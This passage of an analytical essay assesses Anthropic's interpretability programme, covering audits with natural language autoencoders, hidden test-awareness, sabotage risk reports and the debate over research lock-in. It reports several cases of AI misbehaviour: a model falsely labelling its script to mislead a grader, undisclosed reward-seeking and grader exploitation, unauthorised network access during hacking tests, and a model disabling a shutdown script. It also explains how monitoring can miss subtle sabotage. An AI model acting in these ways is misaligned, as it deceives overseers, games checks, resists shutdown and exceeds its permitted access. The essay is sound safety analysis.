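Catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, as with the three model organisms in the safety case sketch. The evidence about false alarms is weaker still, because a procedure that wrongly flagged 78% of sound models would clear two out of two about one time in 20. The more important limit is that the saboteurs were "overt", meaning the researchers had not trained them to conceal anything. The researchers concluded that an audit would probably catch current Claude models if these were openly trying to sabotage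 the company, but this doesn't settle whether an audit would catch a saboteur that tried to hide.

### Explaining behaviour that someone had noticed

Auditors of a real model don't know whether there is anything to find. Many investigations that used interpretability began when someone saw the model do something strange.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "champagne", so the word probably didn't cause the switch. They examined five such conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the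 model used it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

The model seemed to persistently treat the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to detect hints of the original language in English prompts. When the researchers searched the data, they found such examples.

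This may be the best-confirmed finding from a real audit, because anyone with access to the faulty data can read it without relying on the NLA. Researchers didn't need interpretability to notice that the model was answering in Russian, but without it they might have spent a long time investigating the vodka as a possible cause.

Opus 4.6 had another odd habit, which the researchers called answer thrashing. The model would work out that the answer to a maths problem was 24, write 48, notice the mistake and write 48 again, seeming more and more frustrated. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer from its training data before they used an NLA to help investigate.

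In other cases, the internal evidence concerned the model's motive. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. A careful reader could have seen both the macro and the false label. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was thinking about a grader and meant the label to mislead it. If that is right, the label was a deception rather than a leftover from an earlier draft, but claims about a model's thoughts are the kind of NLA output that researchers find hardest to check.

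The researchers tested the same sort of claim in an artificial setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and altered the model's activation to match, as they had when they replaced the rabbit with a mouse, it gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, the description had probably captured something the model was using to decide. However, the behaviour varied with the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the version of the model that customers use.

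Later system cards contain similar findings about motive. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to do what a user wants, and its interpretability analyses indicated that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Behaviour alone would not show whether the model understood that it was doing something wrong. A model that understands this needs a different remedy from one that does not, and only the former can fail deliberately in the sense Olah wanted to rule out.

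Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the same system card, reports that in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading, and in 6% the model was actively exploiting it. The model almost never put this awareness into words. By Digital Applied's account, the awareness changed how the model presented its work, for instance leading it to make a show of transparency, but did not change the code itself.

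### Suspicions that models keep to themselves

The internal evidence that has mattered most to Anthropic's audits is about whether models recognise that they are being tested. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so its good behaviour is less reassuring. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, and it misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Some of its good behaviour had therefore depended on those representations.

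Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. In one well-known test of whether a model will resort to blackmail, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and nothing in its written reasoning suggested that it doubted the story. But the NLA's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

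The researchers took transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and had another model judge whether the description referred to a test. If any description did, they counted the model as aware of the test in that transcript. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated judge on 97% of them.

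The procedure has 50 chances to flag each transcript, so if it wrongly found awareness in one description out of a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. To measure how often it flagged ordinary work, the researchers ran it on 50 sessions in which Anthropic's staff were using Claude to write code. It flagged two (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

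Claude's awareness of being tested was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. Awareness was 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. It was under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

The 4% rate for ordinary coding is based on only 50 sessions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate just above 5% may therefore be no different from ordinary coding. The 26% is much harder to dismiss, but recognising a benchmark problem is not very worrying in itself, and some of the descriptions simply named SWE-bench. The 16% on destructive coding matters more, because that test is meant to show what the model would do if the files were real.

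Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether their measurement changed when the belief should have changed. They pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the measured rate rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more natural. For example, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from a chemist who had made something in the lab and wasn't sure what it was. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell in every evaluation, although several of the differences were too small to mean much.

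In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model expressed it, the opposite of the expected result. This was the only evaluation in which the model mentioned its suspicions in more than 5% of transcripts, so it was the only one with something to check the NLA against. Part of the reason for the low detection rate is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But the NLA's descriptions did not mention the suspicion even next to the words in which the model voiced it.

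The researchers use the percentages to compare evaluations, not to measure the true frequency of suspicion. The percentages are fairly convincing evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes has suspicions it doesn't express, but a low score doesn't show that a model has none.

This is the best case so far of interpretability revealing something that the model's behaviour did not. It revealed a weakness in the audit rather than a new flaw in how the model treats its users. It also makes every clean result on a behavioural test of a recent Claude model a little less convincing.

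### Ruling out what nobody has found

Anthropic has to look beyond individual findings to judge whether a model is safe enough to use. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. The February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 reached much the same conclusion. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* noted that Anthropic also expected narrowly targeted bad behaviours, such as a backdoor that someone had planted by poisoning the training data, to be especially hard to catch.

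By August the company's rating had risen to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model known as Model 2. It deals with three kinds of catastrophic risk, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that it treats misalignment the most formally.

Anthropic argued that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without getting caught. It also argued that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It gave four reasons:

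- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The alignment assessment, which is where the audits come in, makes it unlikely.

None of these reasons is strong enough on its own to support the conclusion, so Anthropic needs them to reinforce one another, but they may share a weakness. If the company's audits are bad at recognising a certain kind of misalignment, the alignment assessment would miss it, and earlier models could have had it too without anybody knowing. The same failure would then explain why experience with those models seemed reassuring.

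Newer system cards rely on older ones in a similar way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model showed "no new concerning alignment properties" and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

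In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

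A model's inability to get away with serious sabotage is only weak reassurance, because a more capable successor would need a new safety argument. The obvious basis for one is evidence about what the model is trying to do, which interpretability was supposed to help provide. Anthropic listed among its report's limitations the possibility that its models' covert capabilities were stronger than it believed, or might change suddenly with scale. It also acknowledged that awareness of being tested might be more common than it thought.

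Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 in March, Anthropic had also shared other material. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced better access for independent evaluators. The review covers the whole argument for low risk, so its conclusions are not specifically about interpretability.

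After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Four incidents give some idea of how monitoring can fall short. In these incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly, which left the models online.

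Anthropic found three of these incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found in it a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. In the roughly seven months between the incident and its discovery, Anthropic had audited and released the model. The company then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter selected. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

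The wider search is good evidence that no similar break-in remains undiscovered in those transcripts. The search was possible because internet connections leave traces, such as web addresses, that a simple filter can find. Subtle sabotage of a safety experiment might leave no such traces. Anthropic told investors in its October filing for a stock market listing that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models and may miss misbehaviour that is subtle or spread over many actions. IBTimes UK reported the filing in *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

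## Did fixed goals free the methods or lock the team in?

After more than five years of work, Anthropic's interpretability tools can help explain why a model did something odd, but they can't show that it has no hidden flaw. Ruling out hidden flaws may just be very hard. Some critics think instead that the team committed to an agenda that was never likely to succeed, while its defenders can point to how often the team has changed course.

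### How to recognise lock-in

A team is locked in if it keeps to a research agenda when the evidence favours another, because it has already spent money on the first or because its members have built their skills and reputations on it. A team can pursue a long shot without being locked in. Suppose one line of research has a 10% chance of a result worth 100 units, and another has an 80% chance of a result worth 10. The first is worth 10 units on average and the second 8, so a sensible team works on the first even though it will probably fail. If bad results then cut the chance of success to 5%, the first line is worth only 5 units and the team should switch, regardless of how much it has already invested.

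Outsiders can't see a team's private estimates, but they can look for signs that it is locked in. A locked-in team would tend to ignore negative results, reword its goals to fit whatever it had achieved, and leave methods that need fewer resources untried. Each of these can have an innocent explanation. Researchers may reword a goal because they have learned that the old version was confused, and a method that needs more resources may do something that the alternatives can't.

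### The case for flexibility

The argument that stable goals left the team free to change its methods has three premises:

1. The goals did not specify a technique.
2. The team dropped or demoted techniques that failed.
3. Later techniques served the same goals as earlier ones.

The first premise is true of the team's writing on superposition, where the team was willing to accept any solution. The second is mostly true, because the team did not stay with softmax linear units and now uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as one tool among several. The third is the weakest, because a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can help an auditor but contributes little to a full mechanistic account.

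The argument also assumes that the goals helped the team choose its methods, but in 2023 Olah suggested that they mostly didn't. He thought interpretability was too young a field to have an agreed framework, and that researchers would do best to follow their own tastes, including their sense of beauty. He expected this to be more fruitful than "explicit back-chaining from safety goals", which means working backwards from the desired result to the steps that would produce it. He wrote that researchers needed a better map of the territory before they could move towards their goals.

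If the team chose its methods by taste, it certainly chose freely, but its goals deserve less of the credit for that freedom. A team that doesn't use its goals to choose a method may also be slow to notice that the method isn't serving them. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), an online dialogue among safety researchers, one participant thought that research could be worthwhile without a careful plan worked backward from a goal, but wanted every project to have either regular contact with a practical task or a clear argument that it would eventually be useful.

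The team usually left a method because of a specific technical failure, such as the inability of feature lists to explain a computation. Evidence therefore had a lot to do with which methods it gave up, though taste may have decided which ones it tried first.

Using AI to interpret AI is a better test, because what the team later did conflicted with its tastes. Olah wanted interpretability to be "purely the domain of human analysis work", if at all possible. He worried about trusting one AI to audit another. There might be ways around this, but he expected many of them to make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods. Still, he wrote that the team would "gladly embrace" automation if it proved to be the best way forward, and he liked the idea of AI speeding up the research while humans verified the important parts.

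In 2026 the team introduced the NLA, in which one copy of Claude describes the activations of another. This is the best evidence that the team was flexible about its methods, since it set aside a preference that its most prominent member had put in writing. The NLA only partly achieved the middle ground. Researchers have verified some important descriptions with attribution graphs or by editing activations, but an auditor who reads thousands of descriptions can't check most of them.

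Olah's worry about shared failures also remains. Astral Codex Ten points out an obvious weakness in asking a copy of a model whether the model is plotting against you. Using a different model as the interpreter would avoid this, but that model might understand the first one less well.

### The case for lock-in

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. A complete account of a model was out of reach.
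2. The team spent years on feature dictionaries because they seemed to lead to one.
3. Simpler tools could have helped detect problems sooner.

For the first premise, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* gives a rough estimate of how complete an explanation would have to be. On a scale where 0% is a crude text predictor based only on how common words or pairs of words are, and 100% is GPT-4, one participant thought that GPT-3.5 would score about 98%. An explanation that recovered 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only things that much weaker models can do, and leave out whatever made GPT-4 more dangerous.

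Existing explanations fell far short of that standard, even for single parts of a model. Induction heads are the subject of one of the team's best-known findings, yet participants estimated that replacing them with a program that did only strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of what the heads contribute.

Another participant replied that the important differences between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 probably lie in a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. If so, researchers could concentrate on those places without having to explain 98% of everything. This is a good defense of detection but not of enumerative safety, which the same participant thought would have to meet a standard of something like 99.9%.

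*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason for pessimism. The researchers made artificial data from known features, so they could count how many an SAE recovered. Three of the four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%, but that similar figure may be weak evidence of how many of the model's real features they contained. Real activations may be easier to decompose than the artificial data, but nobody can check this in the same way. The result came out in 2026, so it can't show that the team ignored the evidence in 2024.

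The second premise is right about the timing, since dictionaries of one kind or another were the team's main approach from October 2023 until the NLA paper in May 2026. The motive is harder to establish. In a public discussion in 2025, Samuel Marks, who led Anthropic's first auditing game, said he hadn't fully appreciated that many people, maybe most, were excited about SAEs as a step toward enumerative safety. He thought those people probably did have to change their minds considerably.

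Marks himself had not been counting on a complete account. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. So people at the same company could work with the same dictionaries for different reasons, only some of which depended on completeness.

### A direct comparison with linear probes

Google DeepMind provided the best evidence for the third premise. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and others on Nanda's team reported an experiment on whether SAEs could help recognise users with harmful intentions. They used Google's openly available model Gemma 2 9B.

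To make the task difficult, the researchers disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks and made harmless requests look alarming, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. They trained classifiers on some of these disguises and tested them on others. They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar disguises, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

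The SAE-based classifiers did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which was nearly perfect even on disguises absent from its training data. A classifier that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could fit them and handle new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar disguises. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when the researchers gave it the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so the SAE had probably discarded information that the task required.

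The SAEs did help the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a classifier could have exploited. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could reveal this kind of problem about as well. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, speculated that the field had invested too much in them, and made research on them a lower priority.

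Marks defended SAEs by disputing what the experiment had tested. He argued that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might not beat an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they use few concepts. But he also argued that a win for an obvious method from outside interpretability is evidence against the usefulness of interpretability in general, and he counted a probe used purely as a classifier as such a method.

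Nanda answered that this experiment was only one of his reasons. SAEs had also done badly at removing knowledge from models, and their few successes seemed to him contrived or limited to discovery. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he argued, finding uses for them shouldn't have been so hard. He could have accepted a score slightly worse than the probe's, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had missed the right concept or that the model didn't have one.

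Marks is right that a poor classifier doesn't prove that a dictionary is wrong about the model, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants to detect harmful requests, who should use the probe. Probes need labelled examples, so they can be used to detect only problems that somebody has already thought of. Simpler tools could therefore have done some of the detection sooner, but they couldn't have replaced a search for unexpected flaws.

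Marks thought that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value came from discovering unexpected problems. He was more interested in cases where researchers know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. For example, a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies may learn to use gender. If almost all the nurses in the data are women and almost all the professors are men, there are few examples from which a probe could learn to tell gender from occupation. Researchers can look through the classifier's features and switch off the ones that concern gender. This worked, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but still expected the approach to be useful where no such simple fix exists.

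### What Anthropic did with the bad news

Anthropic's researchers helped to produce some of the negative results of 2025. In January, two months before DeepMind reported its experiment, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discussed the flaws of SAEs at length, and Smith and colleagues later referred readers to it for a fuller list. Its co-authors included Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, as well as Nanda.

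Marks also volunteered that, in the auditing game, a search engine that looked for training documents by meaning had been a good alternative to the SAE. He took this as evidence that interpretability, his own field, was less necessary for such tasks than he had believed. Subhash Kantamneni, first author of the paper that questioned whether SAEs were useful, was later second author of Anthropic's NLA paper.

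Anthropic tried cheaper methods as well, as when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the model's rate of misbehaviour in existing alignment tests had fallen to zero. Lindsey's group steered the model, using a vector that it got from just two contrasting prompts. If h₁ is the model's activation on a prompt that suggests a test and h₂ its activation on one that suggests real use, the steering vector is

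v = h₁ − h₂

When the group subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this subtraction, although people had hoped they would find cleaner directions for this kind of concept.

The charge that the team neglected evidence is more plausible for the year or so before these results. The team published its work on cross-layer transcoders, a more elaborate kind of dictionary, at almost the same time as DeepMind published its experiment, so it had committed to a larger version of the approach before the most damaging comparisons were available. It could have made more such comparisons itself, though it had made at least one. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work by Bricken and others that used SAE features as classifiers in a biology-related task.

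### Casper's suspicion

Shortly before Anthropic's team published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, MIT researcher Stephen Casper recorded ten predictions about what its next SAE paper would and wouldn't do. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he praised the study's "brilliant experiments" but wrote that it had fallen short of his expectations. He was beginning to worry that "safety washing", or research that serves mainly to make a company look responsible, might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work.

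Safety washing is a different accusation from lock-in, because a locked-in team sincerely believes in its agenda. Safety washing is also hard to test for, since a sincere team and a cynical one could have published the same paper. One reader who replied to *EIS XIII* reasonably suggested that Anthropic could leave some questions about robustness for later, but that Casper's suspicion would look more justified if the company made no significant progress on them within a year. The reader added that independent researchers could do some of the missing experiments but could not have applied SAEs at that scale.

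Within ten months, Anthropic had published both the blind auditing game and *Circuit Tracing*, which measured how far the replacement model departed from the original. Neither showed the methods were robust, but a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to publish figures as unflattering as those in *Circuit Tracing*. Casper also co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Batson and Lindsey, so by then he and members of the team agreed on at least a list of problems.

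### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection

A few weeks after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a broader case against the field in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that neural networks are complex systems, which scientists seldom understand by starting with the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by following individual molecules.

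Their best argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would probably leave out something important about a leading model. The model's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured everything important, it should have been possible to build a far smaller model. The explanation could leave out rare cases, but risks often arise in those cases.

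This is a strong objection to the hope for a short explanation of a whole model. It has less force against explanations of single answers, because a model uses only a small part of what it has learned to answer any one question. It also doesn't quite refute Olah's original idea. He wanted a complete account that people could consult, and never expected anyone to hold all of it in mind, any more than a programmer remembers every line of an operating system.

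Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, claiming that its returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They list several techniques that excited people and then disappointed them, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision. In one study, these maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. Another example is a DeepMind project that took months to find the parts of a large model involved in a single task. The resulting explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

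Saliency maps are not meant to reverse engineer a network, so their failure is weak evidence about Anthropic's programme. The DeepMind example is more relevant, because attribution graphs are also laborious and specific to a prompt.

Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, replies to such sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He gives several cases in which interpretability has improved AI systems, including new model architectures that drew on the discovery of induction heads. Anthropic's early work therefore had practical consequences, but better architectures make AI more capable, which is not the benefit a safety team is looking for.

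Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down through representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Hendrycks helped to develop this approach, so he has a stake in the argument. Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled it, and the team's later study of a global workspace also began with large-scale organisation. Anthropic has therefore moved some way towards its critics' position, but has not accepted their view that it should assume mechanistic interpretability will fail.

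They also gave a social explanation for the field's persistence, arguing that the attention it receives should depend on its results and not on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In a later comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic, apparently Hendrycks, accused the AI safety community of "genius worship" towards Olah. Such deference could cause lock-in, because people may give an admired researcher's ideas too many chances. But the main evidence for it is that the approach was popular, which could also be because people found the arguments convincing.

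### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's team is the most useful comparison, because it had similar ambitions, worked on similar dictionaries and then publicly gave up the goal of complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues said they were disappointed by how little progress this goal had brought. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations with few features. Later they realised they didn't know how useful a somewhat smaller reconstruction error was.

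They now start with a result that would help make advanced AI safe, then choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on a current model that should show whether they are getting closer. One of their examples is Anthropic's auditing game. In exploratory work, they try to decide within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. They also try the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once they made the priority clear in the prompt, it always allowed the shutdown, so they didn't need to look inside the model.

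They answered "Maybe?" to the objection that they were just giving up. They explained that they had given up on complete reverse engineering but not on making AI safe, which they had come to think was possible without it.

This is almost the reverse of what Olah recommended in 2023. Yet DeepMind's favourite example of pragmatic research, the steering of Sonnet 4.5, began with curiosity rather than a proxy task. Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if it made the model think that people were really using it. Lindsey told DeepMind's researchers that objective tasks are useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The example gives some support to Olah's remark about taste. DeepMind's researchers thought that Lindsey's group could work this way because it had great taste and was among the first to see inside new models, where there are many easy discoveries to make.

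Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that people who demand a practical justification in advance will steer away from the most important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Darwin trying to predict how the theory of evolution would change the world before he had thought of it. The warning is fair, but we remember Darwin because his curiosity led to a discovery, and many other curious people discovered nothing. DeepMind's researchers agreed that part of the field should follow curiosity without that justification, but they expected that too many people already did, because researchers enjoy it.

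### Gao's defence of ambition

Within a week of DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which gives only scattered clues. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger, which often reveals at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. People who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will fail.

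Gao's evidence comes from models that OpenAI trained to have very sparse circuits. In 2022, researchers had explained one simple behaviour of an ordinary model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which had over 1,500 channels in total (64 per head). OpenAI's models needed only about half a dozen channels and neurons for a behaviour of similar complexity. Gao admits the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained its models to be easy to understand. Anthropic had earlier tried to make models easier to understand with softmax linear units, but neither approach helps with existing models.

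Gao disagrees with DeepMind's researchers mainly about how to measure progress. They want to judge ambitious work by whether it helps with practical tasks. Gao wants stricter tests of the explanations themselves, such as whether a model still works when researchers remove everything outside the supposed circuit. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available. Gao sees room for improvement in that result, though a sceptic could equally take it as a reason to stop.

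One commenter argued that Gao's goal was unattainable, because being certain of even one claim about a model would require understanding nearly all of the model, to know that nothing elsewhere in it could overturn the claim. If Gao would settle for less certainty, the commenter didn't see why anyone should call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. Another commenter thought deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause of a problem instead of training the model against a detector it could learn to evade.

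Gao counts Anthropic's attribution graphs as ambitious interpretability that gives up some rigour to work on leading models. NLAs are harder to classify. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that they don't provide understanding, because they don't reveal which part of an activation led to a description, and that they are poor monitors, because their descriptions can include invented details. The critique is right about understanding but too harsh about monitoring, since an NLA did help auditors find a hidden objective when they had no training data to search. Most attempts in that setting still failed, though, and a team that had given up on understanding would need better results.

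### People, money and dictionaries already trained

Lock-in often has a material cause, such as staff who know only one technique or equipment that is useful for only one purpose. Anthropic does not seem to have published what it spends on interpretability, so outsiders have little evidence to judge by. In job advertisements for the team in April 2024, Anthropic still described mechanistic interpretability as a small but quickly growing field. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda in 2025, wrote that it had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Lindsey's group had only five people in December 2025, by DeepMind's count. That is a small commitment for a company like Anthropic, and the group produced some of the most useful results.

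The researchers' skills don't seem to have tied them to dictionaries either. In the 2025 Latent Space podcast *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen said he had worked on training Anthropic's commercial models before moving to interpretability, where he led the paper on circuit tracing. He thought that newcomers had relatively few concepts to learn and that the ability to run experiments quickly mattered most. He had seen colleagues take this skill from one team to a completely different one. Someone who can move into interpretability from another field can presumably also move from SAEs to NLAs.

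The dictionaries are a more likely source of inertia because they are expensive to train, but most of the cost comes at the beginning. DeepMind's researchers, who otherwise recommend starting with simple methods, say that anyone who already has cross-layer transcoders and can easily produce attribution graphs should treat them as a standard tool. Anthropic is in that position, so it has good reason to keep using its dictionaries even if, in hindsight, it would have built fewer. The team would be locked in if it kept paying for ever larger dictionaries in the hope of completeness, but its main papers of 2026 were about other methods.

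### From guarantees to diagnosis

The arguments for flexibility and for lock-in both assume that the team was still pursuing its stated goals. But its operative goal, the one it used in practice to judge which results counted as success and to assign people to projects, may have changed while the language stayed much the same.

Whatever a team can't explain is its main problem if it wants guarantees, because the unexplained part could contain a danger, but a team that wants to diagnose problems can tolerate a large unexplained remainder as long as what it does find is true and useful. Anthropic's 2026 methods make sense only if the goal is diagnosis. NLAs leave 20–40% of the variation between activations unexplained, and the Jacobian lens leaves out at least 90% of an activation. These would be poor results as steps towards a complete account, but the methods are valuable for noticing that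 a model suspects a test or is planning something, which is how the team presented them.

The projects that Anthropic features on the team's web page fit this reading too. They are the NLA, the global workspace and a study of how emotion concepts affect Claude's behaviour. None of them is an attempt to list a model's parts or trace all of its circuits.

Diagnosis is also a smaller goal than the older hope of using explanations to fix models. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions. The features were a good sign of trouble, but suppressing them made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise that it shouldn't go ahead.

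If a long-run goal no longer guides most of the team's work, it has become a hope, even if everyone still shares it. The team may have changed its priorities only temporarily, though. Lindsey's December update concerned work that would help within 6 to 18 months, and some of the team's researchers still hope to read a network like a computer program. Nobody broke a promise, since Olah had warned in 2023 that his most ambitious idea might well not work.

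This reading explains more than the other two. It accounts for the changes of method without assuming that an NLA serves the same purpose as a complete list of features, and for the unchanged language without assuming that the team was unaware of its critics. On this reading, the team did show one sign of lock-in, because its working definition of success moved towards what it could achieve. But locked-in researchers typically lower their standard to protect a favourite method, whereas Anthropic's team changed its standard and its methods together, which did little to protect the old agenda.

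The harm was mainly to people outside the company, who couldn't easily tell when the search for guarantees had stopped guiding the work. DeepMind's team announced its own change of direction in December 2025, and within days Ngo and Gao were publicly disputing its reasons. A commenter, apparently Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for the announcement and added that "most people pivot quietly."
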